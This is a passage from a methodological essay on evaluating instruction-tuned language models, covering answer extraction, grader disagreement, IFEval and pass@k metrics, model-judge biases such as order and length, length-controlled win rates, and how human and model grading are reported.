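EleutherAI's contributors then changed the harness to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning the leaderboard. An MMLU score from the harness therefore means little without the harness version. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still listed several obstacles to comparing MMLU scores, including developers reporting results with non-standard prompting techniques.

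### Likelihood scoring and the apparent effect of tuning

Scoring models by likelihoods instead of written answers can also change how much instruction tuning seems to achieve. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 base and tuned models, with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, on 88,910 multiple-choice questions from ten datasets.

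They had a language model turn each question into a set of statements, one for each option. For example, a question about what clouds form becomes a sentence that begins "The type of water formation formed by clouds is" and ends with one of the options. The tested model then read each statement alone, and the researchers took the one with the lowest perplexity as its choice. For a statement of N tokens x₁ to x_N, this is

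perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The statement with the lowest perplexity has the highest log-probability per token, so this is the per-token normalisation from above, applied to a whole sentence. In a separate test, they gave each model the question and the lettered options and extracted the letter it wrote.

Accuracy on the statements rose slowly with model size and then levelled off, and tuning hardly changed it. Accuracy on the written answers to prompts rose steeply. Small models often did worse on the written answers than on the statements, while large models did much better. Tuned models began to do better on the written answers at a smaller size than base models did. A researcher who scored only the statements would conclude that tuning hardly improves a model's answers, while one who scored only the written answers would see a large benefit.

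Bondielli and colleagues think tuning mainly improves how a model selects and expresses an answer, and changes its underlying preferences much less. I find this plausible, though some of the benefit may come from how answers were extracted. Their program counted a response as an error if it contained more than one answer, which happened when a model repeated the list of options. Several base models were also so sensitive to format that a space at the end of the prompt often made them stop without answering.

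Likelihood scoring can still capture the benefits of scale. In a control experiment with 51 of the models, Bondielli and colleagues scored the options by likelihood in the usual way, with the question and all the options in the prompt. Accuracy then rose with size about as steeply as for written answers, and the difference in slope wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.58). The result depended on whether the model could see the options and choose between them. However, the correlation between the two scores across models was only 0.54, so the two methods can still give different results for a particular model, as they did for sensitivity to prompts in Choi's experiments.

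### Finding the answer in the text

Most evaluations of tuned models use written answers, so their scores depend on how the answers are extracted. Lambert and colleagues found that a more flexible extraction rule raised MATH scores by up to 10 points. For comparison, all of Tülu 3 8B's training after the supervised stage raised its MATH score by 12.2 points.

Laskar and colleagues report errors of more than 10% on many tasks when evaluators rely on extraction scripts alone. The scripts worked well on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, but not on SQuAD-V2, where the answer is a phrase. They also failed on open questions, where a model may give a correct synonym or a fact more recent than the reference answer. Laskar and colleagues recommend that people resolve the cases a script can't handle.

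A simple equation shows why extraction matters so much when researchers compare a tuned model with its base:

measured score = p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f

Here p is the share of questions the model really answers correctly, m is the share of correct answers that the rule misses, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose the base model and the tuned model both solve 60% of the problems and the rule never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose also that the rule misses 25% of the base model's correct answers, because they are in odd places, but only 5% of the tuned model's. The base model then scores 45% and the tuned model 57%. The paper would report a gain of 12 points in mathematics, although the training only changed how the model presents its answers.

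A team can detect this by reading a random sample of the responses the program marked wrong. In the example, about 27% of the base model's "wrong" responses would be right. Multiplying that by the 55% of responses marked wrong recovers the missing 15 points. The sample has to include every model in the comparison, because the error rate for one model is a poor guide to the rate for another.

Base models are also hard to score because they may not stop after answering. After solving Janet's problem, a base model may write a second problem and solve that too. A rule that takes the last number in the text, like XTuner's flexible rule, would then return the answer to the wrong problem. Taking the first number is no safer, since it is usually part of the working.

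Some researchers use a small language model to extract the answer. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, used a 0.6-billion-parameter model and told it to return only the first final answer and ignore any later questions. They didn't show it the original question, so that it had less opportunity to influence the result by solving the problem itself. This precaution seems sensible, though the extractor's version and prompt also belong in the record.

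An average score reveals little about such problems, as one case shows. The model card *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 70B SFT* on Hugging Face gives Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct a MATH score of 14.8, while the Tülu 3 paper gives it 69.9. Tülu 3 8B scores 43.7 in both, so it leads Qwen by 29 points in the model card and trails it by 26 in the paper. An extraction failure, a wrong prompt or a copying error could produce a gap like this, but I know of no published explanation.

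### One set of models, two graders

After extraction, a grader decides whether the answer matches the reference. Munjal and colleagues compared base and tuned models on Math-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using two rule-based graders, the benchmark's standard one and Math-Verify. The table shows the tuned model's score minus the base model's.

| Model | Standard grader | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|
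| Llama 3B | +38.2 | +30.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | −12.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | −10.8 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | +7.2 | +3.6 |
| Kimi K2 | +0.4 | −0.4 |

Tuning seems to have seriously damaged the two Qwen models when they are scored with the standard grader, but it made almost no difference with Math-Verify. The small Llama model gains a great deal with both graders, so a large enough effect can remain when the grader changes.

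Both graders make mistakes, so neither is simply better. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different LaTeX command for the fraction. Both graders rejected "C" where the reference had the same letter in brackets inside a text command.

The choice of grader also affects how robust a model appears, so researchers could pick the grader that supports the claim they want to make. Munjal and colleagues tested the models on harder variants of competition problems, designed to defeat memorised solution methods. The tuned Qwen3 14B's score fell from 78.0 to 39.8 with the standard grader, but only from 84.4 to 68.1 with Math-Verify. Kimi K2's score fell more with Math-Verify (from 88.6 to 64.9) than with the standard grader (from 94.2 to 76.3).

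The paper's wider claim, that base models often beat tuned ones, has weaker support. In all its scores, a problem counts as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. For the base models, the researchers forced variety by starting the attempts with different tokens. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, so the 20 attempts will be much alike. They also required the tuned models, but not the base models, to answer in JSON.

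I suspect from the GSM8K results that these differences matter. Without solved examples, the tuned versions of Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 all scored between 67% and 70%, although the largest has about a trillion parameters. With eight solved examples, all four scored above 95%. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to have the same difficulty with grade-school arithmetic, so something in the format or the extraction probably lowered all four scores. The comparison of graders doesn't depend on this, because it concerns how two programs mark the same benchmark.

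### One name for several measures

Even if the grader makes no mistakes, papers can combine its marks in different ways and give the results the same name. For example, IFEval has four scores, because each can be strict or loose and calculated by prompt or by instruction.

The loose rule passes a response if any of eight versions of it follows the instruction. Zhou and colleagues produce these versions by applying every combination, including none, of three edits: removing the asterisks that mark bold or italic text, removing the first line, and removing the last line. An email that had to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and did so in bold fails the strict rule but passes the loose one. The loose rule also passes some responses that break the instruction. For example, a response that is ten words over its limit passes if its last line has at least ten words. Zhou and colleagues therefore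 present the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Which model scores higher can depend on whether the score counts individual instructions followed or prompts in which every instruction was followed. For example, on two prompts with three instructions each, a model that follows two instructions in each prompt scores 67% by instruction and 0% by prompt. A model that follows all three in one prompt and none in the other scores 50% on both measures.

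For the two models that Zhou and colleagues tested, the measures give these results:

| IFEval measure | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| By prompt, strict | 76.9 | 43.1 |
| By prompt, loose | 79.3 | 47.0 |
| By instruction, strict | 83.6 | 55.8 |
| By instruction, loose | 85.4 | 59.1 |
| Average of the four | 81.3 | 51.2 |

Papers and tools differ on which of the four scores to report. EvalScope treats the strict prompt-level score as primary. *Got Compute, but No Data* (2025), on tuning a Finnish model, reports only strict accuracy "for the sake of clarity" and leaves out 31 prompts that ask for languages other than English. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports the average of all four scores and calls this the standard protocol. The average is the hardest to interpret because it isn't a share of either prompts or instructions, and a reader can't recover the four scores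 from it.

The Tülu 3 paper labels its IFEval scores inconsistently. One results table labels them "Strict", but the main results table, the table of settings and the text all describe them as prompt-level loose. The scores are identical under both labels (82.4 for Tülu 3 8B and 80.6 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct), so one label must be wrong. "Strict" is almost certainly the mistake, because the model card for the 70B model lists both scores as "prompt loose", and *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B* on Hugging Face uses the same label for the larger models' scores. I base this on the paper and the model cards rather than on the evaluation code, which names a primary metric in each task's entry, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

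The mistake matters to anyone who compares these scores with a strict score from another paper. In *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), GPT-4o scores 88.4 by the loose rule and 83.7 by the strict one, and GPT-4o Mini scores 83.9 and 81.0. Both differences, 4.7 and 2.9 points, are larger than Tülu 3 8B's 1.8-point lead over Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

#### Pass@1 and pass@10

Coding benchmarks often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

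pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, so a model that solves a problem one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@10 of 89% on it. Researchers often draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The formula gives the chance that k samples chosen at random from the n include a correct one.

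Pass@1 and pass@10 can rank models differently. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt scores only 30% on pass@1 but 97% on pass@10. The first model is more useful to someone who will run a single output without testing it, and the second to someone with tests that can pick out a working program from ten.

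Tülu 3's HumanEval scores, including the 8B model's 83.9, are pass@10. Comparing that 83.9 with another model's pass@1 would make the 8B model look far too good. The model cards state the measure beside the benchmark's name, which prevents this error.

#### Macro and micro averages

A benchmark with several parts also needs a rule for weighting them. A micro average weights every question equally, and a macro average weights every part equally. If a model gets 60% on a part with 1,500 questions and 90% on a part with 100, its micro average is 61.9% and its macro average is 75%.

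MMLU has 14,042 test questions in 57 subjects. OLMES uses the macro average, which weights every subject equally instead of every question, because it better represents the range of subjects. The software's configuration specifies this, according to a copy of its documentation on GitHub. Gu and colleagues found that the choice between the two averages usually makes little difference on MMLU. Weighting can matter more when a paper averages over benchmarks. The Tülu 3 cards have a single row for safety, which is already an average of six tasks, so an average over the rows would give each safety task a sixth of the weight of IFEval.

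### Should the wrong format count as a wrong answer?

Strict extraction counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, while lenient extraction is designed to recover the answer. Both approaches are defensible.

A strict scoring rule checks whether the model follows format instructions such as "end with the number alone", which is part of what instruction tuning is supposed to teach. A program that reads the model's output may fail on any other format. Strict rules are also easy to describe and hard to exploit, while a very lenient rule might accept a response that mentions every option.

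One argument against strict rules is that a benchmark called MATH should measure mathematics, and writing "C" without brackets doesn't show that a model misunderstood the problem. Strict rules also favour models whose training happened to include the benchmark's format. Developers can then raise a score by teaching that format, much as Kung and Peng's models gained 30 points by learning to answer with an allowed label.

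I think whether ignoring the answer format counts as a model's error depends on whether the prompt asked for that format. If it clearly did, the model made a real error, though in following instructions rather than in mathematics. If only the scoring program requires the format, the error is the evaluator's. An evaluator who knows the extraction rule may not notice that the prompt never mentions it.

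Some evaluators instead count failures that the prompt didn't mention. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, gives a response zero on its instruction-following test if it is incoherent, excessively repetitive or in the wrong language, however many explicit instructions it follows. An English reply with the right number of bullet points is of little use to someone who asked in Arabic. But these scores are not comparable with ordinary IFEval scores, even though they use the same strict and loose labels. They also require a judgement about coherence, which IFEval's simple checks were designed to avoid.

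For benchmarks of knowledge or reasoning, I would make the lenient score the main result and report separately how many responses had the requested format. The team should use the same lenient rule for every model, settle on it before seeing the test scores, and check by hand whether it accepts wrong answers. They should also count separately the responses that hit the length limit before giving an answer, since these are neither mathematical nor formatting errors.

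Reporting both lenient and strict scores is more useful than reporting one because readers have different needs. If one model gets 80% of the answers right under the lenient rule and 60% under the strict one, while another gets 70% and 69%, the first is better for a student who reads the whole reply. The second is better for a company whose software rejects malformed answers, unless the company can repair the format afterwards, as Munjal and colleagues did when their models left out a closing bracket.

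## Grading open-ended answers with models and people

A person or a model judge has to grade emails, short stories and other answers that have no reference answer. The evaluations of two chatbots from March 2023 are early examples of these methods.

### Alpaca's draw and Vicuna's 90%

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on demonstrations that OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had written. Five student authors then compared the tuned model's answers with text-davinci-003's, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

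The Alpaca post names the graders and the source of the prompts, a public set of everyday requests such as emails and social media posts. It doesn't mention ties, how many people graded each pair or how often they agreed. With 179 comparisons, the margin of error is about plus or minus seven points, so the near-even result fits anything from a clear loss for Alpaca (43%) to a clear win (58%). The result doesn't show that the models were equally accurate, and Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca seemed to hallucinate often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Alpaca had learned to write like text-davinci-003, which probably helped it with graders who judged answers by reading them. The team called the evaluation preliminary and warned that it might be limited in scale and diversity.

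LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) used GPT-4 instead of the students to grade answers. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, thought good chatbots answered Alpaca's test prompts too well for people to tell the chatbots apart, so it had GPT-4 write harder questions. It used 80 of them, ten in each of eight categories. For each question, LMSYS gave GPT-4 the answers from Vicuna and one rival in the same prompt, and GPT-4 scored both out of 10. LMSYS then added up the scores.

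| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total as a share of the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

LMSYS put "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the title of its Vicuna post, with the asterisk leading to a note that calls the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". The figure is Vicuna's total score from GPT-4 divided by ChatGPT's. Even weak answers get several points out of ten, so this ratio stays high when one model is plainly worse. The untuned LLaMA-13B's total was 74% of Vicuna's, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. LMSYS also reported that GPT-4 scored Vicuna at least as high as ChatGPT on 45% of the questions, so ChatGPT scored higher on the other 55%.

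Vicuna's total score ranged from 638 to 704 depending on which model it was compared with, though it apparently gave the same 80 answers each time, so GPT-4 was scoring each answer partly by comparison with the other answer in the pair. LMSYS said that GPT-4 was poor at judging mathematics and code. It didn't state in its post which answer GPT-4 saw first, although it released its evaluation code.

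### From pairs of answers to a win rate

If the scores depend on the rival anyway, it is simpler to ask the judge which answer is better and count the wins. *AlpacaEval*, software that grew out of the Alpaca project, works this way. It starts with a fixed set of instructions and a reference model, originally text-davinci-003, whose answers serve as the opposition. The tested model answers the same instructions. For each one, the software puts the instruction and the two answers into a prompt for the judge, a particular version of GPT-4, and records which answer it prefers. The average over all the instructions is the win rate:

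win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / number of instructions

A win rate of 60% means that the judge preferred the model's answer to the opponent's on 60% of the instructions. The figure depends on the judge, its prompt, the opponent and the instructions. The same answers would score lower against a stronger opponent. AlpacaEval's second version replaced text-davinci-003 with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable.

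The order of the answers also needs a rule, because judges tend to favour one position. The invented example below has five instructions, and the judge sees every pair of answers in both orders.

| Instruction | Preferred when the tested model's answer comes first | Preferred when it comes second | Score from both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tested model | Tested model | 1 |
| 2 | Tested model | Reference | ½ |
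| 3 | Tested model | Reference | ½ |
| 4 | Reference | Reference | 0 |
| 5 | Tested model | Tested model | 1 |

The tested model wins 80% of comparisons if its answer always comes first, 40% if it always comes second and 60% if the evaluator averages both orders. AlpacaEval picks the order at random. Over many instructions this removes the advantage of either position, but it adds noise: here, a random order could give 40%, 60% or 80%. Judging each pair in both orders avoids this noise but doubles the cost. It also shows how many verdicts depend on the order, which is two of the five here.

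The way an evaluator counts ties can change the win rate as much. Suppose a judge gives a model 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses. The win rate is 55% if a tie counts as half a win, 57% if the evaluator drops ties, and 70% if a tie counts as a win, as it does in Vicuna's 45% figure. AlpacaEval gives each side half a win when the two answers are identical.

AlpacaEval also stores its judgements and reuses them when the same instruction and pair of answers come up again. A second run can therefore reproduce a win rate exactly without testing whether the judge is consistent.

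### Order, length and self-preference

LMSYS followed its post with a fuller study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which named the three best-known judge biases. GPT-4 agreed with human judges over 80% of the time, but when two answers were close, its verdict often depended on their order. The researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed GPT-4 the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs and mostly favoured the first answer on the rest. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, was consistent on 24%.

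To test for length bias, the study took answers containing a list, added a reworded copy of the list with no new information, and checked whether the judge chose the padded version. GPT-4 did so 9% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each did so 91% of the time. The evidence on self-preference was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 about 25 points higher, but each also favoured some other models, and the study couldn't determine whether this was a real bias.

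Later work has found the same problems in other settings. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that use model judges outside English or across languages. In one, by Devine, GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt five times, with the answers reshuffled each time. Only 8.4% of the top-ranked answers and 20.2% of the bottom-ranked ones kept the same rank in all five trials. In another, by Raju and colleagues, judges tended to prefer long explanations to good code, and to prefer English answers even when the user had asked for another language.

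These errors partly cancel in an average, so a judge can be good enough to rank models even if it is too unreliable to identify which answers were bad. Watts and colleagues, also covered by the review, compared GPT-4 with human judges in ten Indian languages. Agreement on individual pairs was moderate (0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and it fell to 0.31 when the judge scored one answer at a time. But the human and GPT-4 comparisons produced fairly similar rankings of the models, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

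Evaluators can measure some of these biases on their own data. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a design in which five judges compare every pair in both orders under each of three sets of criteria: a standard one, a strict one that rejects any answer with a material error, and one that requires the judge to check the facts first. This gives six verdicts per judge and 30 per item. In one item, the task is to give two rhymes for "Moon". Swapping the order changes only whether "Soon, Loon" appears as Response A or Response B, so if the verdict changes, the cause can only be position.

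### Correcting a win rate for length

Randomising the order does nothing about length, since a long answer is long in either position. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct for it with a logistic regression. They model the probability that the judge prefers model m to the reference b on instruction x as

P = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φₘ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

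Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the overall difference in quality between the two models. In the second, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out for large values, so making an answer five times as long helps it little more than making it three times as long. The third term accounts for instructions that suit one model better than the other. After fitting the equation to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the second term to zero and average the resulting probabilities. This average estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers had been as long as the reference's.

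Suppose the quality term is 0.2 on a typical instruction, the length term is 0.8 and the third term is zero. The predicted preference is σ(1.0), or 73%. Without the length term it is σ(0.2), or 55%, so most of the model's apparent lead came from its longer answers.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or verbose and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Without length control, the win rate was 22.9% for the concise version and 64.3% for the verbose one. With length control, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous chatbots, from 0.94 to 0.98.

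A regression can't separate padding from useful detail. If a model writes longer answers because it explains more, and people want the explanation, length control unfairly lowers its win rate. The remaining ten-point gap between the concise and verbose versions may be leftover bias or a real difference in quality. A paper should therefore report the win rate with and without the correction, along with the average answer length. It should also say which win rate is its headline result, because corrected and uncorrected win rates aren't comparable.

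### Which judge settings matter

The fullest recent comparison of judge designs is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* by Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026). They tested ten reasoning models as judges on two tasks. In the first, the judges rated how positive or how toxic a sentence was, and the researchers compared these ratings with average ratings from 10 to 15 people. In the second, the judges saw a hard exam question, the reference answer and an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether Gemini's answer was correct. The researchers varied the judge model and the amount of detail in the prompt on both tasks. They also varied the rating scale on the first task and the reasoning effort on the second.

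The average judge came close to the human ratings, with a mean deviation of 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. On the exam answers, the judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the worst design was right 92.7% of the time. These accuracy figures are partly circular because, for 553 of the 600 answers, the researchers took the verdict of at least 90% of the judges as the truth. All the judges agreed on 429 of those answers, so none could be counted as wrong on them.

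The next table shows the average change in results when only one choice varied. Leniency is the share of a judge's errors that credit a wrong answer rather than reject a right one.

| Choice | Sentiment rating (1–7) | Toxicity rating (1–7) | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | Not tested |
| Detail in the prompt | 0.05 | 0.15 | 18.1 points |
| Judge model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 23.2 points |
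| Reasoning effort | Not tested | Not tested | 2.3 points (not significant) |

Vaugrante and Hagendorff call the judge model the dominant source of variation. This holds for the exam answers and for whether a judge rates too high or too low, but for toxicity the choice of rating scale mattered slightly more. Most of the effect of scale choice came from the −3 to 3 scale. Judges using it overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint. Without it, scale choice moved toxicity ratings by only 0.07 points.

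Two equally accurate judges can give a model different scores if one is more lenient. A judge that is right on 96.5% of 600 answers makes 21 errors. With the shortest prompts, 81.3% of errors were lenient, so the judge would credit about 17 wrong answers and reject about 4 right ones, making the model's score about two points too high. With the most detailed prompts, 52.4% of errors were lenient, so the two kinds of error would nearly cancel. In the extreme case, two judges with this accuracy could give the same model scores seven points apart, if one made only lenient errors and the other only strict ones.

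Some judges came close to these extremes. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were lenient under every design, while three OpenAI models made no lenient errors on the 124 answers where most but not all judges agreed. Self-preference is a possible explanation, since another Gemini model wrote the answers. But the experiment included no answers from other companies' models, so its results can't separate favouritism towards related models from general leniency.

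The best judge varied with the prompt and scale. Across the 12 combinations, five different models came first on sentiment and six on toxicity. GLM-5.3 ranked first on toxicity in four combinations and ninth in two others. When a paper picks the best of several judges using only one prompt and scale, the result may therefore mostly reflect that setup. Averaging the ratings of three different models cut the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

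For a win rate, these results support focusing first on choosing the judge model, and using two or three from different companies if the budget allows. Low reasoning effort looks like a safe default for checking answers against a reference, since it changed neither accuracy nor leniency. Any ordinary rating scale will probably work if its midpoint has no special meaning. It is less clear how detailed the prompt should be. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts, but in their data detailed ones brought toxicity ratings closer to people's and made the judges of exam answers less lenient. Teams have to publish the prompt they use.

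All this is indirect evidence about pairwise comparisons, which the study didn't test. Its tasks involved nothing like answer order, and the 2023 results give no reason to leave answer order to a default. The study also found that design choices mattered more when the task was more subjective, and choosing between two well-written emails is surely more subjective than checking an exam answer against a key.

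### Do researchers check their judges?

The usual way to check a model judge is to compare its grades with people's on some of the same answers. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation. The share of papers with a model judge rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. In 2025, 16% explicitly checked the judge against people. That seems to be a share of all the papers, in which case about a third of those with a judge checked it. They also found that judges tracked people's ratings much better for overall quality than for specific criteria such as fluency.

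A judge that has been checked in one setting may not be reliable in another. Of the 33 papers in *Challenges and Recommendations*, 23 compared the judge with people or reference labels in at least one language, but some did so only where it was easiest. One team built a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers did not check the judge, and three of those graded answers in languages with little training data, where judges are least reliable.

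### Human grading has gaps of its own

Comparing a model judge with people is informative only if the human grading is sound, and papers rarely give enough detail to assess that. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long generated texts. It checked whether each paper reported 20 items that a reader would need to understand or repeat the study, and counted an item as reported if the paper gave any information about it.

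| Item | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
| Qualities the graders judged | 98% |
| Number of texts graded | 85% |
| Number of graders | 77% |
| Instructions to the graders | About 50% |
| Agreement between graders | 46% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Decision of an ethics board | 11% |
| Statistical measures | 9% |
| Calculation of the sample size needed | 0% |

The median paper reported 7 of the 20 items. Mei and colleagues expected most studies to report 15 or 16, since not every item applies to every design, but only five papers reported more than 13. 22% described any procedure to ensure the quality of the grading, and 19% discussed the limits of their human evaluation. Of the papers that identified their graders in any way, 13% had used their own authors as graders, as Alpaca's team did.

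The typical study was also small, with three graders and 170 texts. If each text is one comparison between two models, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. A team would need roughly 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%. None of the 284 papers reported such a calculation.

Agreement between graders is the best available clue to whether they understood the task in the same way. Researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

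κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two graders agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each had answered at random in their usual proportions. Mei and colleagues' annotators agreed on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51, which implies that chance would have produced about 61% agreement. Low agreement isn't always a fault, since people can reasonably prefer different answers, but it limits how closely a judge can agree with all of them.

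Even careful authors can report inconsistent figures. Mei and colleagues include an example paragraph that fits the essential details of their study into a few lines, to show that lack of space is no reason to omit them. The paragraph gives their agreement on the yes-or-no questions as 73% with a kappa of 0.54, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51.

The problem is older than instruction-tuned chatbots. In 2022, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* described human evaluations as widely varied and hard to replicate because they were poorly documented. It checked 66 papers on 29 points of good evaluation practice, covering datasets and automatic measures as well as human grading, and found that papers followed them 27% of the time on average. The two lists are too different to show whether practice has improved since. Mei and colleagues looked for better reporting in papers that used people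 to check a model judge, where reporting is especially important, but found no obvious improvement.

### What the new checklists ask for

Two groups published checklists for model judges in 2026. The more detailed one, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026), has 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context of the evaluation, its criteria, the trial phase, the final setup and the validation. To rerun the judge, a reader needs the setup card, which records the model's family, version and size, the date of access, the generation settings, the full prompt, the cost, and the calculation that turns the judge's output into a score. If the judge is a closed model, the card also records whether the authors offer an open alternative.

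The card for the trial phase is just as useful, because authors use it to report which judges and prompts they tried before choosing one, and how those performed. Picking the most favourable judge prompt is a form of tuning, just like picking the most favourable test prompt, even if the paper gives the final prompt in full.

The checklist in *Challenges and Recommendations* is shorter and concentrates on whether the judge can be trusted. It covers whether researchers tried more than one judge or considered a measure that needs no language model, and whether they compared the judge with people in every language and described those people. It omits the judge's version, its prompt and the order of the answers, so a paper could satisfy the checklist even if its evaluation were impossible to rerun.

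Neither list covers everything a paper needs to report about a win rate. The LLJ Cards include questions about whether the evaluation compares answers in pairs and how the authors computed the score, but none of the 45 questions covers answer order, ties, the reference model or length. A paper that reports a win rate has to add those four details. It should also give the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, which helps readers judge how far to trust the other results.

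### When the judge is withdrawn

Most judges are closed models. GPT models served as judges in 26 of the 33 multilingual papers, and 13 papers used only closed judges. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that closed models may change or disappear without notice, which makes even a well-documented study difficult to replicate exactly.

When a judge model is no longer available, its published win rates still record how often that judge chose a model's answers, and the models it graded under the same protocol can still be compared with one another. But nobody can add a new model to that comparison. If a team grades its model with the judge's successor and sets the result beside the old win rates, any difference may reflect the change of judge as well as the difference between the models.

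Saving models' answers solves most of the problem of models being withdrawn. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003 in January 2024, but anyone can still use it as an opponent because its answers to AlpacaEval's instructions are public. If a paper publishes its models' answers, rather than only an average score, a later team can run a new judge on the answers of both old and new models. If the paper also publishes the old judge's verdicts, the team can calculate how often the two judges agree on the same pairs, even after the old judge has been withdrawn.

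A silent update to a judge model is harder to deal with than a withdrawal, because the model's name stays the same and the evaluation still runs. Using a dated version of the judge helps where the company offers one. A team can also keep a few hundred pairs of answers with known verdicts and rerun them before each evaluation. If many more verdicts change than usually change between two runs on the same day, the judge has probably changed.

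Anyone can download and keep the weights of an open judge, which removes the risk that it will be withdrawn. Only 3 of the 33 multilingual papers used open judges alone. Open judges aren't necessarily less accurate. One of the reviewed studies compared judges with human labels and found that GPT-4o was six to eight points more accurate than the open Llama and Qwen models in English, but slightly less accurate than Qwen in the other European languages. Open judges still need to be checked against people, though. When another team used the open model DeepSeek-V3 to grade legal summaries, the model's scores had a correlation of only 0.26 with lawyers' scores.

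A fixed judge also becomes less reliable as the tested models improve, because it may have to grade answers to problems it couldn't solve itself. Developers can also train their models to score well with it, deliberately or by picking whatever raises the score. An open judge has the same order and length biases as a closed one, and the software and hardware that run it can still alter some verdicts. For a result that should last, it is sensible to grade the same answers with the best available closed judge and one open judge, and to publish both win rates with every verdict. The paper should also say whether the two judges agree on which model is better. If they do, later readers will lose little when the closed judge is withdrawn.

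## Comparing a model with others

A win rate is already a comparison between two models, because it comes from judging their answers side by side. A team that measures its own model's accuracy also needs scores for other models, which it can get by running those models itself or by copying published scores. Copying avoids the work of running the other models and the risk of running them badly, but a copied score is useful only if the team's own protocol matches the one that produced it.

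### What comes with a copied score

The ARC-Challenge scores in the first section came from two of the six sources that Gu and colleagues compared. The other four are the papers that introduced Llama 2, Mistral 7B, Falcon and OLMo. The table covers six of the seven models in the comparison, and its last column gives the scores under OLMES.

| | Leaderboard | Llama 2 paper | Mistral paper | Falcon paper | OLMo paper | Llama 3 documentation | OLMES |
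|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT 7B | 47.7 | 42.6 | – | – | 46.5 | – | 45.7 |
| Falcon 7B | 47.9 | 42.4 | – | 44.5 | 47.5 | – | 49.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1 | 45.9 | 43.2 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 49.4 | – | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | – | 55.5 | 54.9 | – | – | 78.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.2 | – | – | – | – | 78.6 | 79.3 |
| Solved examples | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
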